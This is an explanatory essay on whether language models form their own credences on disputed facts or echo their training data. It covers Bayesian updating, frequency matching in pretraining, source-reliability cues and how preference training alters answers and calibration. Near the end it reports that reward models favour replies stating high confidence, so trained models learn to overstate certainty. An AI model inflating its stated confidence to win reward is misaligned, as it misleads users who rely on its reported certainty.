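# Whether a language model has its own view of a disputed fact or repeats the consensus of its training data

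## What it would mean for a model to hold its own credence

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing by people who disagree on some questions. When asked how likely a disputed claim is, the model will still usually give a number. That number may reflect the evidence about the claim or only how many people have asserted it.

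Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how likely it is that the virus behind COVID-19 first reached people through a laboratory accident, and the assistant answers "about 30 percent". The reply doesn't show what the 30 percent stands for.

The model's answer could be an echo, meaning that it depends on how often the training text asserts each view, regardless of what evidence the writers had. If roughly a third of the relevant text favoured a laboratory accident, the model would give that explanation a probability near 30 percent, even if all those writers had copied the same newspaper column.

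A model's credence could instead come from weighing evidence. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) gives an example. To estimate how probable a leak was in advance, the paper multiplies the chances that a research group pursued a particular line of work, that the work would yield a highly transmissible virus, and that the virus would escape. For the chance of escape, it cites a typical estimate of about 1 percent a year for each full-time worker at biosafety level 3, based on records of earlier leaks. It argues for at least 10 percent a year for a project run at the less strict level 2. Each of these inputs is open to dispute, but the dispute would be about laboratories and viruses, and changing an input would change the estimate.

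The number could also be a learned manner of answering. Developers train assistants to sound measured on controversial subjects, and "about 30 percent" sounds measured, so a model could produce it as a stock phrase without having made an estimate.

### How a model comes to give an answer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a run of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a loss function then penalises the network according to how far its probabilities are from a distribution that assigns all the probability to the actual next token. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the penalty,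 and the process repeats until the probabilities closely approximate those of the training text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. The loss function contains no term for truth, so it rewards predicting a popular error as much as predicting a fact that appears equally often in the same contexts.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by giving it sample dialogues, collecting ratings of its replies and rewarding the replies they want, until it reliably writes as one character, the assistant persona, with a manner and stated opinions. How that character handles uncertainty depends partly on company policy. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, dated January 2026, Claude should tie its uncertainty to evidence and sound reasoning even where official scientific bodies take another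 position, and should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It should also, by default, show professional reticence about its own opinions on hot-button political issues such as abortion. Training for that reticence could easily lead the model to give vague or middling figures on politically charged factual questions too. *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* proposes that a model's uncertainty is a real epistemic stance rather than a trained phrase if the model has received the reasons for being uncertain, could have reached a different answer without penalty, and still agrees. Ordinary users have no way to check whether training met that condition.

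Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that has written that two studies share a data set can then give a credence that depends on that fact. If it answers at once, it must do any such work internally before it gives a number. Keeling and Street cite a 2022 finding by Jason Wei and colleagues that prompting models to reason step by step substantially improves their arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. However, a model can also write out reasoning for an answer it would have given anyway.

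### Credence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two norms that most Bayesians accept. First, credences should behave like probabilities, so a credence of 0.7 in a claim requires 0.3 in its denial. Second, when new evidence arrives, a reasoner should assign zero credence to the possibilities it rules out and scale up the rest in proportion.

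For a single claim the arithmetic is easiest in odds, the credence divided by one minus the credence. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio: how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the claim, and one below 1 counts against it. Bayes' rule doesn't specify the starting odds, so two careful people can read the same studies and reach noticeably different credences. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent starting odds, while objective Bayesians also require them to be free from bias.

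Whether language models have credences in the sense that people do is unsettled. Keeling and Street find it plausible that they do but call the evidence inconclusive, and they doubt that current techniques would track these credences. Even good calibration, where a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, would not settle the question, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Newer work gives more reason to treat stated confidence as a measure of belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers an underlying belief from many of a model's responses about the same case, then checks how much of that belief's predictive power is captured by a single probability that the model states outright. The stated probability captures over 90 percent of it for the best models but is a significantly worse summary for weak ones.

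That result makes it reasonable to treat a capable model's stated figure as a credence in a working sense, because the figure is consistent with the rest of what the model does. It doesn't show where the figure came from, since a person who had absorbed every opinion from the neighbours could also be consistent about them.

### Expert consensus and the consensus of the training text

"Consensus" can mean expert consensus, which is the distribution of opinion among qualified people, or training-data consensus, which is the balance of assertions for and against a claim in the text a model was trained on. A model that only repeats consensus follows the training-data kind, which can differ from expert consensus for ordinary reasons.

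Copying is the most obvious reason a claim can appear often in text without having been checked by many people. One press release can become hundreds of web pages without anyone else checking the claim, while a specialist who thinks it too silly to discuss adds no pages at all. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 leading AI models in June 2025 on false claims then spreading online. It found a false claim or a failure to answer in 40 percent of the responses, which it attributed partly to repetition drowning out reliable information. The audit concerned fast-moving news, where chatbots may draw on fresh web pages, so it illustrates the effect of repetition but doesn't measure how much repetition in the training text contributes.

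Some groups also write far more of the text than others. *Same question, different history* (2026) collects earlier findings that models' answers to global survey questions lean toward United States and European positions, and that their factual answers vary with the language of the question, because some languages have much more training data than others. The paper itself studies contested inventions. Russian writers have long credited the radio to Alexander Popov, while Italian writers credit Guglielmo Marconi. Tallying all the world's text on who invented the radio would largely measure which country had published more about it.

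Training data can also contain outdated views. Doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, working in the 1980s, implicated a bacterium. Medical opinion changed, but a collection of text that includes the older books and articles still contains the abandoned view, stated as confidently as when doctors accepted it.

### First-order and all-things-considered credence

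A reasoner who cares about evidence must also decide whether to count other people's opinions as part of it. A first-order credence is the one supported by the evidence about the claim itself, leaving out how many people believe it. An all-things-considered credence counts those opinions too. The reference entry *independent impression* traces the distinction through online discussions of how far to defer to others, including posts by Katja Grace from around 2017 and an essay by Gregory Lewis, who separated "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered".

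Deference is often sensible. A patient who has read two papers on a drug should give the view of experienced pharmacologists more weight than their own reading of those papers. But deference has limits, one of which can be calculated exactly. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a language model has to judge which of two urns a chip came from. It gets a chip of its own and a report from a simulated reporter, who draws another chip and names its colour truthfully 80 percent of the time. A report of reliability *q* can multiply the odds by at most *q*/(1 − *q*), which for this reporter is 4, and a reporter who is right half the time contributes nothing. Opinion therefore counts in an all-things-considered credence as evidence of limited strength, and the limit depends on how the person formed the opinion.

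An average of opinions can also easily count one person's opinion twice. Say three people study a question separately and reach credences of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which average to 0.5. If one of the doubters hears the first person's figure, moves halfway to 0.6 and reports only the new figure, the average rises to 0.6 although nobody has learned anything new about the question. Models learn from human writing, which is full of such adjusted opinions, usually with no note of the adjustment.

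### The independence test

With these terms the question about the 30 percent can take a more exact form. Let *E* be the evidence about a claim, *M* the balance of opinion on it, and *c* the model's credence. Then

*c* = *f*(*E*, *M*).

For an echo, *f* depends only on *M*, so any two situations with the same balance of opinion give the same credence, however different the evidence. A first-order credence depends only on *E*, and an all-things-considered credence depends on both. The independence test is to change the evidence with opinion held fixed, then change opinion with the evidence held fixed, to see which changes move the credence. In the sense that matters here, a model has its own credence to the extent that the credence responds to *E* while *M* is held fixed. This can vary from one topic to the next.

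Suppose there are 100 documents about some claim. In 90 of them the author asserts the claim, but all 90 authors copied one study. In the other 10 the authors deny it and report two further studies, independent of the copied one and of each other. An echo is the share of assertions, 0.90.

Now take an idealised weigher who starts with even odds. Let the copied study have a likelihood ratio of 3, so that its result was three times as probable if the claim is true, and let each of the other two have a ratio of 1/2. The odds come to

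1 × 3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75,

which is a credence of 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43. The weigher thinks the claim slightly more likely false than true, in the face of a nine-to-one majority. All the work lies in noticing that the 90 documents contain one piece of evidence between them. A weigher who missed this, and treated every document as fresh research, would multiply by 3 ninety times and end up all but certain of the claim, further from 0.43 than the echo is.

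A single reading cannot separate the two. If the weigher had begun with odds of 12 to 1 in favour, because of strong background knowledge, the same three studies would have left odds of 9 to 1, and that is a credence of 0.90, the echo's figure exactly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, make a related point with a coin. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both support a forecast of 0.5 for the next toss, yet one more toss should shift the forecast based on two tosses much further. So the test has to look at movement. Here is what happens to each figure when the collection changes, with the weigher back at even starting odds:

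| Change to the collection | Share asserting the claim | Echo | Weigher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| The copied study proves worthless (ratio 1); all documents stay | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| The 90 documents rest on three independent studies, each with ratio 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Someone deletes 80 of the 90 copies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

If a credence moves with the evidence while opinion stays fixed, it is not a pure echo, but a credence that moves with opinion is harder to interpret because reasonable deference has the same effect. Suppose the weigher at 0.43 learns that a specialist who is right four times in five accepts the claim based on work outside the three studies. Counted in full, her opinion multiplies the odds by 4, from 0.75 to 3, which raises the all-things-considered credence to 0.75. If she had read only the copied study, her opinion should add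 next to nothing. Adding or deleting mere copies is a cleaner test, since no sensible form of deference responds to them.

Experimenters can run versions of this test by changing a model's prompt. Changing the evidence behind what a model learned in training is much harder, and *E* and *M* may not be fully separable for a system that has received most evidence only as somebody's assertion.

The test is needed because comparing a model's answers with the consensus doesn't show whether the model is echoing it. Competent experts are usually responding to good evidence, so anyone who weighs the same evidence well will usually agree with them. If the experts and a weigher were each right on 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would still agree on 82 percent of the set. Shared evidence would push the agreement higher. Disagreement with the experts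 doesn't show independence either. Experts who had traced the 90 documents to their one source might well settle near 0.43, while a model at 0.90 would disagree with them because it was echoing the documents.

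## How pretraining turns conflicting texts into a probability

The texts in a pretraining collection contradict one another, and no label marks the ones that are right. At each position in a text, the loss function charges the network

loss = −log *p*(actual next token | preceding tokens),

where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.61. Training lowers the average charge over the whole collection.

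Take the disputed invention of the radio. Suppose the words "the inventor of the radio was" occur in 100 otherwise similar passages, with Marconi's name next in 70 and Popov's in 30, and treat each name as one token. If the network gives Marconi a probability of *p* and Popov the rest, its average loss over the 100 passages is

−[0.7 log *p* + 0.3 log(1 − *p*)].

| Probability given to Marconi | Average loss |
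|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The loss is lowest where 0.7/*p* = 0.3/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.7. A network that gave Marconi a probability of 0.99 would have more than twice the minimum loss. Its loss would be just as high if historians had settled the matter in Marconi's favour, because the 30 other passages would still be in the collection. This frequency-matching argument is the main reason to expect a base model to echo its training data.

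*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining more generally as density estimation, which means fitting one probability distribution to another. The optimal base model therefore matches the distribution of its training text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. The paper also argues that pretraining leaves a model fairly well calibrated, meaning calibrated to the training distribution, but its proofs assume that every statement in that distribution is true. When the text contains errors, the same fit calibrates the model to how often people assert a claim.

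Real models don't reach an exact match, which would take a prohibitive amount of text. This matters most for facts that few documents mention. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors. A base model's probability for an obscure claim may therefore reflect what similar sentences tend to look like, rather than the evidence or anyone's opinion about the claim.

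### A vote among simulated authors

Nobody can count every opinion in a real training collection, so Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, built collections in which they knew every opinion. They simulated groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors with views about the order of 200 items, which can be pictured as tennis players ranked by height. Each author ranked some of the players, never contradicted themselves, and wrote short texts in an artificial language with sentences such as "player 2 is taller than player 3". The researchers created 120 such groups, had each produce 101,000 texts, and trained a fresh model on each collection. They measured a model's degree of belief by blanking out the word for "taller" or "shorter" and taking the probability the model gave to each.

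They compared that figure with a vote in which an author counts as 1 if they held the view, 0 if they held the opposite and 0.5 if they had expressed neither. When more than two-thirds of the authors had a view they could express on a sentence, the mean squared difference between belief and vote was only 0.010 to 0.024, a typical gap of about 0.10 to 0.15. When no author could have written or denied a sentence, the vote was 0.5 by definition, but the models often gave figures far from it. The simulation has no true ranking of the players, so it can't show whether those figures were good inferences from related sentences or guesses.

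Voting sentence by sentence can produce contradictory answers even when every author is consistent. Suppose one author ranks three players A, B, C from tallest to shortest, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three authors say A is taller than B, two say B is taller than C, and two say C is taller than A. A model that tracks the vote gives each claim a probability of about 0.67. These probabilities are only just consistent with one another, and turning each one into a yes-or-no answer gives three statements that cannot all be true.

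Betz and Richardson apply a stricter rule from fuzzy logic. They found that some of their models violated as many as one in five of the constraints they checked, and that models tended to violate more constraints when the authors' votes also violated more (a correlation of 0.54). They suggest that the same process partly explains why models trained on ordinary text contradict themselves. One older model, XLM-RoBERTa, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

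The researchers then had each model write texts that drew consequences from its own stronger beliefs, and trained it on those texts. In one set of groups, the rate of violations fell from about 15 percent to under 4 percent. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. A model can therefore move away from the consensus of its training data without receiving new evidence, though greater consistency does not necessarily make it more accurate.

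### An immediate answer as a weighted vote

The simulated authors all wrote in the same style, and each had an equal voice. Real documents differ, and a network can use the difference because the loss depends on what follows a particular context. The probability of an answer is then a weighted average,

*p*(answer | context) = sum over kinds of source of *p*(kind | context) × *p*(answer | kind).

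Suppose 90 percent of the text about a dietary supplement comes from forum posts and 10 percent from clinical reviews, and that 80 percent of the posts but only 10 percent of the reviews say it works. Across all the text, the share saying it works is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If a prompt opens with the vocabulary of a clinical review, and this raises the probability that the document is a review to 80 percent, the same network should give 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. It would be odd to call either figure the base model's own view, because the model has a separate probability for each kind of document it might be continuing, and the prompt determines how much weight each one gets.

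In 2024 the AI researcher Owain Evans gave an early account of what this means for an assistant that answers immediately, which he presented as partly speculative and not based on new experiments. He proposed that the assistant's answer aggregates many human answers from the training text. Answers count for more if they come from documents that are relevant to the question or that have features associated with true answers during training. In his account, the assistant doesn't evaluate the evidence before it replies. For example, when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false, GPT-3.5 immediately said no, and Evans was confident that it had not checked the proof, which most people who can state the theorem haven't checked either.

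Evans didn't think this made the models parrots, because a parrot repeats one speaker and a model implicitly averages many. An average over many forecasters is usually more accurate than most of them, and a model's average could have the same advantage across a far wider range of subjects. But averages fail when nearly everyone shares a strong bias, and Evans expected models to fail there too.

Evans also described three ways in which evidence could affect an answer without a written chain of thought. A model might recognise a false claim by pattern, much as an experienced mathematician senses that a proof is wrong. Evans doubted that this would be reliable, because in some fields even the best human experts can't trust their immediate intuitions. A model might also do a few steps of reasoning internally while producing a single token. For example, to answer whether Eisenhower was born before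 Orwell, it could retrieve both dates and compare them, although GPT-4 struggled with such questions when the years were close.

The remaining possibility is that some of the weighing happens during training. If the training text contains all the facts that settle a question, a network that stores them compactly might also learn the answer. Evans thought this unlikely for a complex scientific question, because models trained on "A is B" often failed to learn even that B is A. He also conceded that a pure vote couldn't fully explain models' answers, since they can answer simple arithmetic questions that appear in no document. But when a model writes out long reasoning, the steps can determine its answer.

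### Where marks of reliability come from

Experimenters have tested the weighting part of this account by giving models conflicting statements that differ only in their apparent source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) replaced the names in facts about famous people with meaningless aliases. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about the aliases, mixed with statements saying whom each alias stood for. Each of these statements began with one of two random strings. One string marked statements that agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and the other marked false statements.

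In a second round of training, the model received new statements about new aliases, without questions to check them against. It then answered questions about those aliases better when the statements had included the reliable string. The string meant nothing before the experiment, so the model must have learned in the first round that it marked reliable statements. The effect was modest and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

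In a variation of the experiment, a source's record outweighed direct evidence about particular claims, which led the model to absorb false statements. The researchers made the strings imperfect guides, so that some statements with the usually reliable string were false and some with the usually unreliable one were true. When the strings were still right most of the time, the model absorbed the false statements from the good source more than the true statements from the bad one, even though the training data included answers that contradicted the false statements and supported the true ones.

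Style can have a similar effect. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, fields of study and employers. They wrote the two versions in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel, and trained LLaMA-2-7B on the same number of texts for each. They then counted how often the model gave the higher probability to the facts from each version.

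Facts in newspaper style won 63.9 percent of comparisons against facts in novel style and 60.7 percent against facts in social-media style. Correctly spelled facts won 59.5 percent against poorly spelled ones, while newspaper and scientific-report styles did equally well against each other. Newspaper-style facts still won 64.8 percent when the test sentences read like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching their style. The advantage of newspaper style over social-media style also grew with model size in the Pythia family.

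Li and colleagues proposed that formal text has this advantage because it agrees more often with the rest of the training data. To test this, they gave some of the invented people additional biographies, written in a neutral style, that supported one version or the other. When the newspaper and novel versions had equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared, even for people who had no additional biographies. When nine texts supported the novel version for every one that supported the newspaper version, the preference reversed. The researchers created a preference in the same way for invented newspaper names, and even for issue numbers above or below 1,000 of the same publication.

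So a source's mark of reliability is at least partly a record of its agreement with other texts. That record can carry over from one subject to another, which gives careful sources some extra weight when they disagree with an equal number of careless ones. But if most of the training text shares a mistake, sources that repeat it will seem more reliable on that subject than sources that correct it. Both experiments trained existing models further on artificial data, so they show that models can learn to use these cues but don't measure how much the cues contribute in full-scale pretraining.

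### Whether correct answers have an advantage

None of this requires truth to have an advantage of its own. One argument for such an advantage is that regularities are easier to learn than exceptions. A network that learns to multiply lowers its loss on thousands of problems with one set of parameters, but it has to memorise each random error separately, and memorising one doesn't help it predict the next. Wrong answers might therefore get less probability than their frequency alone would give them.

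Krestnikov (2026) tested this directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. For example, the correct answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, but an incorrect solution might contain a mistake in the last step and give 2x + 11. In the other version, every error of a given type followed one false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which would turn the same problem into 6x + 5 − 4x, or 2x + 5.

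Earlier experiments of this kind usually compared the probability of the correct solution with that of a single incorrect one. This overstates any advantage. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which of ten possible errors will appear. It gives the correct solution 0.5 and each error 0.05, so the correct one wins every comparison by ten to one, although the model is only reproducing the frequencies in its data. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the program generating the problems could have produced:

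share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each possible error)].

Because each problem appeared once with each kind of solution, a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50 percent, no matter how many errors are possible. The table gives the results in percent.

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the data | Random errors: pairwise comparisons won | One false rule: share |
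|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

Against random errors, the largest of these models gave the correct solution a probability of 59.0 percent, nine points more than frequency alone would predict. Under the older measures, the excess would have been 28 or 37 points. The smaller models showed no advantage on this data. Their very low scores don't mean that they favoured errors, because small models also assign some probability to solutions that never appeared. On a second set of problems, from a different generator, models with 12 million or more parameters showed the advantage, and the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.4 percent.

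The correct solutions had no advantage over the single false rule at any size. The scores fell slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to have higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores ranged from 46.7 to 49.3 percent.

This experiment comes close to an independence test of pretraining. Both versions of the data assert the right and the wrong answer equally often, so a model that only echoed its data would score 50 percent on each. The 86-million-parameter models scored 59 percent on one and about 49 percent on the other, so something besides the number of assertions affected their probabilities. The cause seems to have been how predictable the wrong answers were, rather than the fact that they were wrong.

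In a further experiment, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov varied only how the training data picked the one it used. When the choice was random, models with 474 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of 54.9 percent. When one visible digit in the problem determined the choice, so that a model could learn to predict the wrong answer, the share fell to 43.4 percent. Rules that depended on two or three digits were harder to learn, and the share was about 49 percent. The difference between random and learnable errors persisted up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the shares were 56.6 and 43.7 percent. Even with learnable errors, the correct answer remained more probable than the particular wrong answer in the data. The low shares might also partly reflect that the models learned the arithmetic less well.

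Krestnikov originally made a stronger claim, that correct answers win because they compress better. Two experiments seemed to support this, but the revised paper withdraws both as evidence. The first replaced the single false rule with several, chosen at random for each problem. The correct solution won 79 percent of pairwise comparisons with two false rules, up from 47 percent with one, but its share of the total probability stayed at about 48 percent. The second experiment made a single false rule more complicated by having it store between 1 and 64 constants. The correct answer's share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent when Krestnikov counted only the error in the data, but fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent when he counted every possible error. In both experiments, the model only became less sure which error to expect. Compression may still explain the advantage over random errors, but these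 experiments don't show that it does.

The simplest rule in that last experiment is an exception to the main finding. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in each problem and left the remaining steps correct. The correct answer beat it with 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why this rule did worse than the others.

Frequency had a strong effect when one kind of solution outnumbered the other. When 60 percent of the solutions followed a false rule, the smallest models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72 percent of comparisons. When 80 percent followed it, that figure rose to 90 percent. Random errors had a weaker effect. When solutions with random errors outnumbered correct ones four to one, the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct solution 36.1 percent of the probability, compared with the 20 percent that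 frequency would predict.

These results come from a single-author preprint, and most of them are from artificial mathematics. Even the largest models were far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. One 413-million-parameter model of an older design gave correct answers almost no advantage over random errors, so the effect may depend partly on architecture. The finding about consistent errors also held for ordinary prose. When Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced words consistently throughout the false half, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo", the models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 46 to 49 percent of comparisons.

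### Frequency and correctness in larger models

Studies of models trained on ordinary text find that frequency matters there too, but they rarely separate frequency from correctness. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through pretraining and found that the more often a fact appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it correctly. This relationship emerged early and strengthened as training continued. A model that only repeats its training data would show this pattern, but so would one that needs many exposures to retain a fact. Telling the two apart would also require counting how often the text asserts the competing falsehoods.

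*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined cases where a model gave a wrong answer even though its internal state contained enough information to recover the right one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the general leaning across contexts favoured the wrong answer in 67 percent of these failures, and that leaning was stronger for more common tokens. Removing the component of the internal state associated with token frequency shifted the models toward rarer words but recovered the right answer in only 1.7 to 5.4 percent of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1 percent for a random change of the same size.

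Common words therefore have an advantage, but it explains few of these mistakes. Word frequency is also different from how often a claim is repeated, since thousands of documents can repeat a false claim made of rare words. A 2023 study of inference is more relevant to the question. According to the survey of earlier work in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), it found that models may judge whether a conclusion follows by whether the training text contains it, instead of by the given premise.

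### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

In practice, the difference between random and consistent errors matters more than one would expect from Krestnikov's nine points. If 40 percent of the documents mentioning a battle give the correct year and the other 60 percent are spread evenly over 20 wrong years, a model that only matches frequencies gives the correct year a probability of 0.40 and each wrong year 0.03. Its most probable answer is right even though most of the documents are wrong. Krestnikov saw a related pattern when he had models write out solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of the problems, and those trained with a false rule solved 35.5 percent.

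If the 60 percent all copy the same wrong year from one encyclopedia, the most probable answer is wrong, with a probability of 0.60, and any weight the model gives to encyclopedias will raise that probability. Medical writing about stomach ulcers before the 1980s resembled this case much more than the case of the scattered years. Doctors applied one mistaken explanation to patient after patient, in formal, well-spelled journals that agreed with one another. Every cue described here would have pointed a base model trained on that literature toward stress and acid as the cause.

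A shared error is easier to detect if it conflicts with other things in the training text. Krestnikov added problems in which the results of a false rule had to pass a check from another area of mathematics. The correct solution then won 60.5 percent of pairwise comparisons at 86 million parameters, up from 51.4 percent without the checks. He did not repeat the measurement with the stricter share, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is consistent with training doing some of the weighing that Evans thought possible. Such checks are available throughout arithmetic, whereas a disputed historical or medical claim may be connected to few other facts in the text.

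Pretraining can therefore give a model a better answer than counting assertions would. It partly filters out scattered mistakes and can favour sources with a good record, which will often bring the model's answer close to that of competent experts. These experiments give little reason to expect the model to correct a mistake those experts share, unless the mistake conflicts with something else they wrote.

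## How post-training changes what a model gives as its own view

A base model can give a claim one probability when continuing a clinical review and another when continuing a forum post. Users of an assistant expect a single answer, which post-training produces by rewarding some replies over others. The people who give the rewards may not know whether the claim is true.

### How ratings change an answer

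Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example questions paired with good replies. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) points out that the distribution of these replies needn't match that of the pretraining text, because developers include only helpful ones. If the people who wrote the examples gave the textbook position on every disputed question, the model learns to do the same.

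Raters then compare pairs of replies to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score replies in a way that predicts the raters' choices. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B))),

where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. If three-quarters of raters prefer A, its score ends up higher by log 3, or about 1.1.

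In the last step, training shifts the language model's probability toward replies with high scores. If the score were all that mattered, as Wagner and Abend note, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the single highest-scoring reply. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model. With the usual penalty, of strength *β*, the best trade-off is

new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((*r*A − *r*B)/*β*).

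In the earlier example of who invented the radio, suppose the model initially answers "Marconi" with probability 0.70 and "Popov" with probability 0.30, and three-quarters of the raters prefer "Marconi".

| Penalty strength *β* | Factor multiplying the odds | Probability of answering "Marconi" |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | above 0.9999 |

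With a weak penalty, a three-to-one preference among raters makes the model almost certain to give the preferred answer. Real training stops short of this optimum, and reward models' scores also depend on things like length and tone, so the table shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the raters' preference in place of the likelihood ratio. Whether that preference should count as evidence depends on how the raters formed it. Raters who had checked the patent records would be passing on evidence about the radio, while those who preferred the name they learned at school would be adding their own opinion to those already in the training text. The reward model would score the replies the same way in both cases.

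### Choosing among views the model already has

Ratings can change a model's answer without teaching it anything about the claim. In the earlier dietary supplement example, wording the prompt like a clinical review was enough to change the base model's answer. Post-training can make such a change permanent. If raters prefer replies that sound like a careful clinician, the model will draw more often on text that careful clinicians wrote.

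*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) describes one account in which pretraining teaches a model a range of characters and post-training selects and refines one of them. On this account, the assistant may acquire opinions on subjects that no rater scored, because they fit the character.

They also gave a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and its post-trained version an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (animate and purposeful rather than mechanical). The base model scored within the human range on good, safe and alive, and just below it on enticing. The post-trained model scored significantly lower on good, safe and alive, and about the same on enticing.

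Both versions were describing the same world, so something in Meta's post-training lowered the scores. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause was the choice of character or new content in the training examples. It also covers only one pair of models and very broad beliefs. Still, it shows that post-training can change what a model reports about the world as well as how politely it reports it.

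### Changing the confidence

Preference training can also change how confident a model seems without changing which answer it favours. Wagner and Abend explain part of this with a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. A model asked for the probability of heads should answer 70 percent, but if asked to predict the next toss, it should always say "heads", which will be right 70 percent of the time. If it said "heads" 70 percent of the time and "tails" the rest, it would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time.

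Training that rewards correct predictions therefore pushes the probability of the word "heads" toward 1, even though the coin hasn't changed. Anyone who read that probability as the model's credence would conclude that the model had become certain of heads. But the model might still answer "70 percent" when asked for a figure, so its token probabilities can change without changing the probability it states.

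The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which tested the model on part of a multiple-choice exam called MMLU and reported its expected calibration error. Researchers calculate this by grouping answers by the probability the model gave them, finding the gap between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaging the gaps. The error rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training, or from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

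Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern with free-form answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration.

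A model's stated confidence can also be wrong because of how reward models score replies. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models tended to score a reply higher when it stated high confidence, regardless of its quality. A model trained with such a reward learns that stating "95 percent" gets a higher score than stating "60 percent".

This damage depends on what the reward measures. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a model to give an answer along with a confidence *q*. They rewarded it for being right and subtracted a penalty of (*q* − 1)² if the answer was right or *q*² if it was wrong. If the model's real chance of being right is 0.7, its average penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.7, so it gets the most reward by reporting its confidence accurately. On a set of multi-step trivia questions, calibration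 error was 0.37 under a reward for correctness alone and 0.03 under the new reward, with nearly the same accuracy.

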